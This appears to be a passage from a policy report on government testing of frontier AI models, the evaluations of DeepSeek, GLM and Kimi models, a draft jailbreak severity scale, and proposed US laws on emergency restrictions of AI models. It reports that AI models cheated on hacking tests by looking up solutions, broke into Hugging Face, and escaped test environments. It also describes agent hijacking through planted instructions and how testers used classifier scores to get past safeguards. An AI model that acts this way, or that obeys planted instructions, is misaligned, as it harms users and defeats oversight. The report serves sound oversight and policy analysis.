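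Both accounts come from companies that chose what to disclose after fixing the flaws. A company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, though, so the findings are probably real. It is less clear how much the testers' connection with national security helped. UK AISI, which is not an intelligence agency, filed more than a dozen detailed reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see which changes to a prompt brought them closer to getting past the classifiers.

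The companies gave this access voluntarily, almost a year before Commerce restricted Fable 5. A safety regulator with good engineers and the same access might have found many of the same flaws. But Anthropic credits governments with special expertise in analyzing intelligence and working out how attackers behave, which a new regulator would need time to build.

Private researchers can also find what government testers miss. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got around them, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions reports that several other companies had jailbroken the model.

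### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

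One set of CAISI tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox where one email tells it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. A secure agent would ignore that instruction. In CAISI's simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over login details.

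CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

These findings are useful to any business choosing a model, whatever it thinks of China, but the models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI must have reached them through a hosted service, where a developer can add filters that a bare copy of DeepSeek's weights lacks. Those filters may explain part of the gap. A company that downloads DeepSeek and adds no safeguards would still face the risk that CAISI measured.

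In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, AI developer Eric Hartford calls CAISI's report a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objects that it contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He is right about the missing evidence, but CAISI's hijacking results don't depend on it, because an honest developer can release a model that is easy to hijack.

His criticism of the framing is stronger. CAISI put its security results alongside findings on price, popularity and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic reports that the rates were low, at about 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

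Propaganda can mislead users, so a safety regulator might test for it too. But NIST reported no test for any other government's propaganda. CAISI's later work also made clear that a model's country of origin doesn't determine whether an attacker can hijack it.

### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had put the gap at about two months. The difference shows why governments want private tests. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. The public scores are less reliable if the problems were in the models' training data. PortBench might also be harder, but outsiders can't see its questions to check.

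To combine results from different tests, CAISI uses a method from the design of school examinations. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be about 14 times better. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. A single score doesn't show how much the gap varies by subject, though, and the two models were nearly level in mathematics.

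CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which made it harder to select only those that favored American companies. It was also willing to publish a result that helped a Chinese competitor. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 report had found DeepSeek more expensive.

CAISI's July report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was even more favourable. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on the model, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits without any stated bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI warns that these results understate how easily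 people could misuse the model, because users can strip out an open-weight model's refusals.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the company launched the model and before its own deadline for releasing the weights. In one test, the model had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) points out that the network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

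| Report | Ability | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Chinese propaganda or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Behind American models | 12 times more likely than American models | Answered 94% with a jailbreak | Tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | No public attack worked | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-building tasks | Not reported |
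| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber skills well behind the best American models | Not reported | Safeguards didn't stop cyberattacks | Not reported |

CAISI also measured censorship when it evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The three 2026 reports no longer cover censorship, which makes them easier to read as security evidence but gives users less information about bias.

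CAISI also checks whether models cheat. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online. Counting those as successes would have overstated the model's skill. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was a far more serious version of the same cheating.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. On the day Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

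- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and how few attempts someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

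The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The final ratings run from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

Two invented cases show how the criteria can conflict. In the first, a paragraph posted on a popular forum gets a model to write phishing emails on the first attempt. Older models can write the same emails. In the second, a team of specialists spends three weeks finding a technique that gets a model to write new exploits for power grids, banks and telephone networks. No other public model can do this. Each exploit takes dozens of skilled attempts, and nobody outside the team knows the method. The scores below use an illustrative range of 0 to 4 for each criterion.

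| Criterion | Phishing prompt | Specialist exploit technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 0 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Simple total | 8 | 8 |

Simple addition rates the cases as equally serious, which few security experts would accept. An agency worried about foreign intelligence services might triple the weight of capability gain and breadth, because those services have skilled staff and plenty of time. The phishing prompt would still score 8, but the specialist technique would score 24. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the evidence, and two agencies with different missions could reasonably choose different weights.

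The scale would have clarified the June dispute but not settled it. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique offered almost no capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. The NSA apparently thought users could remove the guardrails, which would imply a much higher score for breadth. Officials would have needed test results to support that score.

Anthropic published the scale as a draft and asked for criticism. The company plans to use it to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, but neither the government nor another developer appears to have formally adopted it. The scale covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help rate a dangerous biology answer or a model that breaks into a company's systems without being asked.

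### What the testing misses

CAISI still concentrates on the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that Lutnick listed in 2025, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. His list does not include medical advice or harm to children. The NSA's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, includes a colleague's warning that the government might not notice other dangers, such as biological weapons or models that speed up AI research, until they materialise.

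CAISI has begun to fill some of these gaps. According to NIST, it has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives a person. UK AISI has done more work on loss of control. It says one of its teams attacks the systems that developers use to monitor their own models.

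Outsiders can check only a small part of the American work, because CAISI's main public reports since 2025 all concern Chinese models. Even those reports rely partly on secret questions. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure even if it was useless to a terrorist.

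Independent testing can partly make up for this. UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers can compare two governments' results. Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's benchmark this way. The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, a process the Federation of American Scientists criticizes for having "no outside validation". An error in the benchmark could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

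CAISI is also very small for its task, with about 30 staff and a fraction of its British counterpart's budget. Rasser notes that even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls it "chronically underfunded". The Institute for Progress, another think tank, thinks CAISI needs about $84 million a year to be properly equipped.

Intelligence agencies have far more money, but they can't easily turn it into AI expertise. Rosen and O'Brien warn that the government hires and grants security clearances too slowly for a crisis. Their colleague Theo Bearman adds that private evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers gave them. He doubts that government testers can keep up alone. The executive order gives independent evaluators no apparent role in building the benchmark.

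### Do developers hide what they find?

A security agency with the power to remove a product may learn less from the company that makes it. Anthropic lost both its models the day after officials heard about one jailbreak. The next developer to find a flaw might fix it quietly, especially since no federal law requires a report. Companies might also search less thoroughly for flaws, because they can't be blamed for concealing ones they never found.

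There is no public evidence that any developer has withheld a finding from the government for this reason. In the best-known events since June, developers disclosed problems. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic then reported intrusions by its own models. Anthropic also opened a programme for people to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with the company. It attributes the programme partly to the shutdown, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports.

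These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. The companies' most detailed accounts of flaws that government testers found date from September 2025, before any developer had lost a model to an export-control order. And if a company did successfully hide a flaw, there would be no public record of it.

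AI Frontiers reports that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. This shows reluctance to invite outside reports, but a company could have many reasons for it, including the work of sorting through thousands of trivial submissions. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer parallel, because some cryptographers censored themselves for fear of losing future licences. If CAISI published how many flaws AI companies reported to it before and after June 2026, it could show whether they have reacted the same way.

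## How could the authority be designed differently?

Congress could let officials pull a dangerous AI model within a day but require them to explain the facts behind the order, hold a hearing and set an end date. Anthropic got none of these protections when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three large bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Another bill would give Homeland Security a shutdown power. Outside Congress, Martijn Rasser wants an independent review agency, while the Federation of American Scientists would keep the June executive order and add outside checks.

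### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more sponsors and shows the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined her on it, though the two are still talking. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force.

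Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and that the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors published it as a discussion draft on 2 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and it is the only current Commerce Department proposal with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The government could also restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after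 OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September a Republican senator was preparing a separate kill-switch bill, but Congress had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

The table compares the main designs. A dash marks a point that the published summaries leave open.

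| Design | Who decides | Standard | Whose evidence | Remedies | Time limits | Publication and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers and Commerce's own assessment | Suspend or restrict all or part of a model's use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Final orders published; hearing, then federal court |
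| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | Approval before release | Private verifiers | Refuse approval | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Federal safety standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release, halt a model, fine a company | Most rules start after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Capable of "catastrophic harm" | — | Restrict or shut down | — | — |
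| Rasser's agency | Independent agency | Validated security finding | The agency and accredited outside evaluators | Graded, from a patch to an emergency order | 72 hours for an emergency review, 30 days for a full one | Unclassified findings; court review |
| Federation of American Scientists | NSA and other cleared agencies, as now | Classified cyber benchmark, as now | Federally funded research centres | Existing powers only | 30-day review, as now | Published criteria for trusted partners |

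### A repeat of June under the FRONTIER Act

The emergency power in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to list what created the risk, the criteria for lifting the restrictions and any repair that could solve the problem, a list Anthropic did not have in June.

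The secretary could also restrict particular users, purposes or ways of reaching a model, or make access depend on specified safeguards. For example, an order could block answers about cybersecurity and leave the rest of the model unrestricted. The text doesn't require the secretary to start with the mildest order that would work. But he would have to lift any part of an order that wasn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and he would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to do so.

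A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, Commerce would have to prove its case and show the developer all the information it relied on. The secretary could then issue a 90-day final order, and renew it only with a new written finding based on current facts.

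These rules would protect a company much more than the Export Control Reform Act does, but they would still allow considerable secrecy. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and a company could challenge a provisional order in court before the final order only on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown lasted 18 days. If Commerce had used this power instead of export law, it could have imposed and lifted the whole shutdown under a provisional order that no court reviewed and the public never saw. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

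The July text would also make this the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who used another law for that purpose. Without this clause, BIS could send another letter even if there were a new regulator. But the clause has a large gap. Lutnick based his June letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and Commerce could give the same reason next time, arguing that it was controlling exports, not preventing an imminent catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, as the judges in the Pentagon case did.

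### How much danger is enough?

Under the July FRONTIER text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The text defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because this definition applies to the risk rather than the incident, officials wouldn't necessarily have to show that an attack was about to happen.

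The private verifiers would instead ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier example, the model's expected harm was $200 million and its benefits were $300 million, so a verifier could reasonably find the risk acceptable. But the model's 2% chance of causing $10 billion in damage might also count as a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage. If so, the verifier would have to refer the model to Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend it without considering its benefits. Congress could remove this conflict by using one test for both decisions.

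The authority in the Kill Switch Act apparently depends on what a model is capable of. That would give Homeland Security very wide discretion, because officials could say that any model with strong hacking skills is capable of catastrophic harm, even if its safeguards are working and nothing has gone wrong.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower test. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a Politico report described in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state laws. It could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, according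 to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

That criticism also partly applies to the July FRONTIER text, which uses the same numbers but covers more kinds of weapon. Its exclusivity clause would take away powers officials have now. A government that can act only on clear statutory grounds will sometimes have to leave a worrying model on sale. Congress would be accepting that risk in exchange for fewer mistaken or vindictive orders.

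### A jailbreak on day 1, day 3 and day 30

Suppose a respected researcher reports a narrow jailbreak in a widely used model. A series of prompts gets the model to write working attack code for one brand of office router. Nobody is known to have used the technique in an attack. The developer thinks it can train a filter in two weeks to block the technique.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
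| Present law | BIS can require a licence by private letter | The licence requirement continues | No expiry date; BIS decides when to lift it |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably no grounds for an order | Commerce can act if tests reveal an imminent catastrophic risk | No emergency restriction unless the danger has grown |
| MONITOR Act | The model is already on sale with approval | The regulator can block it if it proves dangerous | The developer's next model will need approval |
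| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in the company can start testing | Commerce can halt the model only for a serious and immediate danger | Commerce can act if the model fails federal standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown if it deems the model capable of catastrophic harm | The same | The same |
| Rasser's agency | Emergency review starts if the threat looks acute | Temporary order, here probably for a patch and monitoring | Written determination, or the order lapses |
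| Federation of American Scientists | No new power; BIS keeps its own | The same | The same |

Rasser's agency suits this case best because its remedies get stronger as the danger increases. A narrow jailbreak would normally lead to a patch and monitoring. If the model gave attackers moderate help, the agency could limit access and require better logs. It could temporarily restrict a high-risk ability whose safeguards users could bypass, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

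Rasser's proposal is weakest on the first day, because it reserves the 72-hour review for credible, acute threats, and officials may not know whether a jailbreak is narrow until they have tested it. If they assume it is narrow, they could miss something serious, and if they review every report, the agency will have little time for anything else. A severity scale like the one Anthropic proposed could help them sort reports, provided the developer isn't the only one scoring them.

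If testers found on day 3 that the same prompts also produced working attacks on power grids, Commerce could issue a provisional order that day under the July FRONTIER text. If the developer immediately asked for the order to be lifted, Commerce would have to answer by day 17, about when the filter should be ready. If the developer also asked for a hearing on day 3, Commerce would have until day 33 to decide. On day 30, the developer could therefore still be waiting for a ruling on whether the order was justified, with no final order to challenge in court. Repairing the model would get it back on the market faster than contesting the order.

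The SAFE AI Act could give officials better evidence in those first three days, because its evaluators would already be working inside the company and would have tested the model before deployment. But most of the bill, including the provisions for evaluators, would not take effect for 18 months. The secretary would get Commerce's strongest remedy, the power to halt models, almost immediately.

### Speed and secrets

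Security agencies can act quickly, as they did in June, and they already have legal powers and information that others lack. A new regulator would need time to hire experts, get them security clearances and write rules. The agencies' defenders can also point out that some evidence is too sensitive to share with a developer. The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse because its July text requires Commerce to show the developer everything it relied on, and the hearing provision makes no exception for classified material. An intelligence agency might withhold its best evidence to keep it from the developer, and Commerce would then have to drop the case or argue it with weaker evidence. Congress could let a cleared representative of the developer see the sensitive evidence.

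Rasser thinks a separate agency could get most of these advantages by borrowing staff from the NSA and the national laboratories and by running classified tests on its own computers. He answers the objection that nobody can properly test a frontier model in 72 hours by saying that the agency would only have to check one specific claim, using results from its earlier review of the same model. This seems right for a jailbreak that a researcher can demonstrate, but it is less convincing for a warning based on intelligence about who plans to misuse a model, because nobody can verify that by testing the model.

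Officials also acted fast in June but needed almost three weeks to agree on terms for bringing both models back, which suggests they acted before they knew what they wanted. Existing powers help only if they fit the problem, and the legal basis for applying export law to a hosted model was weak.

The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with the security agencies. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. These centres have secure facilities and can't freely take outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assess. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so while they could catch technical errors in the NSA's benchmark, they might be less willing to say that the NSA was worrying about the wrong dangers.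 The Federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, a simple change that would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Would a new regulator be independent?

A regulator with a safety mission could publish its reasons and look beyond foreign access and cyberattacks. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. But the July FRONTIER text covers only catastrophic risks, so its verifiers would have no more reason than the NSA to study harms such as bad medical advice.

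None of the three bills would take the decision away from the Commerce Department. If Congress had passed the July FRONTIER text before June, Lutnick would still have decided whether to suspend Fable 5. He would have had to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but he would have appointed the under secretary himself and could have ignored the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for saying so little about the office that would run it. Because the bill changes the procedure but leaves the same department in charge, it would test whether procedure matters more than the choice of agency. A secretary who has to prove his case at a hearing may behave differently even if his department's mission hasn't changed.

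Rasser proposes a more independent agency. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and its funding would be protected and come from Congress instead of fees from AI companies. He would also restrict moves between the agency and industry, have the Government Accountability Office review its work, and make the agency expire unless Congress renewed it. A fixed term wouldn't necessarily stop a president from firing a regulator. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. The expiry date could also give industry a chance to lobby for weaker powers in return for renewal.

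Industry might capture such an agency more gradually, since its experts would probably come from AI companies and hope to return to them. Rasser replies that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because it began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary that nobody independently checked. His example is less clear than he suggests, because Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic. Still, requiring the agency to publish its findings would make it harder for any executive to get a rival's product banned with a phone call.

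He also argues that a trusted review could help American companies sell abroad. He compares it to FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Allied governments could likewise recognise American reviews and save developers from repeating them in each country. After losing Fable overnight, those governments would probably want to see the agency decide against Washington's wishes a few times before they trusted it.

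### Separating testers from decision-makers

A company may tell a tester more if the tester can't take its product away. A tester without that power also has less reason to exaggerate a danger to justify an order. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers. The July FRONTIER text would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier. Trahan's office argued for an earlier version by saying that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the verifiers would compete with each other, while Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only for imminent catastrophic risks.

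The verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer might prefer the least demanding one. To prevent this, the July text would require verifiers to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, and they would lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But it would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Their reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers and victims would have few ways to discover or punish careless work.

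An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would put testing in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already know about nuclear weapons. Government testers wouldn't need to please a customer, but they could easily run out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raises this objection to a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but gives it no power to block them. Under that framework, the developer can go ahead once a deadline passes, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. If a review took ten people a month, CAISI's staff of about 30 could do three at a time, and a fourth developer might release its model without a review.

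Extending the deadline until the tester finishes would solve that problem, but a shortage of staff would then amount to a ban. Under Rasser's plan, by contrast, a restriction lapses if officials miss their deadline. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but the agency would need enough funding to meet its deadlines, or its restrictions would keep lapsing.

### Doing without licences

Some of the administration's own policy rests on the view that the government shouldn't license AI models. A licensing office can delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and defenders need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Established companies can also afford reviews more easily than new ones. Criminal law, lawsuits and the threat of public scandal would still give developers reasons to be careful.

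The July FRONTIER text comes close to this view. It has no general approval requirement, and most of its duties involve publishing and following a safety framework, hiring auditors and reporting incidents. It also counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which California decided fell below the threshold in its own law. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would formalise the administration's current approach by requiring approval for each advanced model.

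A coalition of more than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, rejects a mostly voluntary system in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). It argues for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, makes a similar argument in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. An emergency power used only after a model becomes dangerous would also come too late for an open-weight release.

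Even without a licensing law, companies may need permission to release models, as Anthropic found in June. If Congress wants a system without licences, it will have to limit export controls and the other existing powers as well as decline to create a new regulator.
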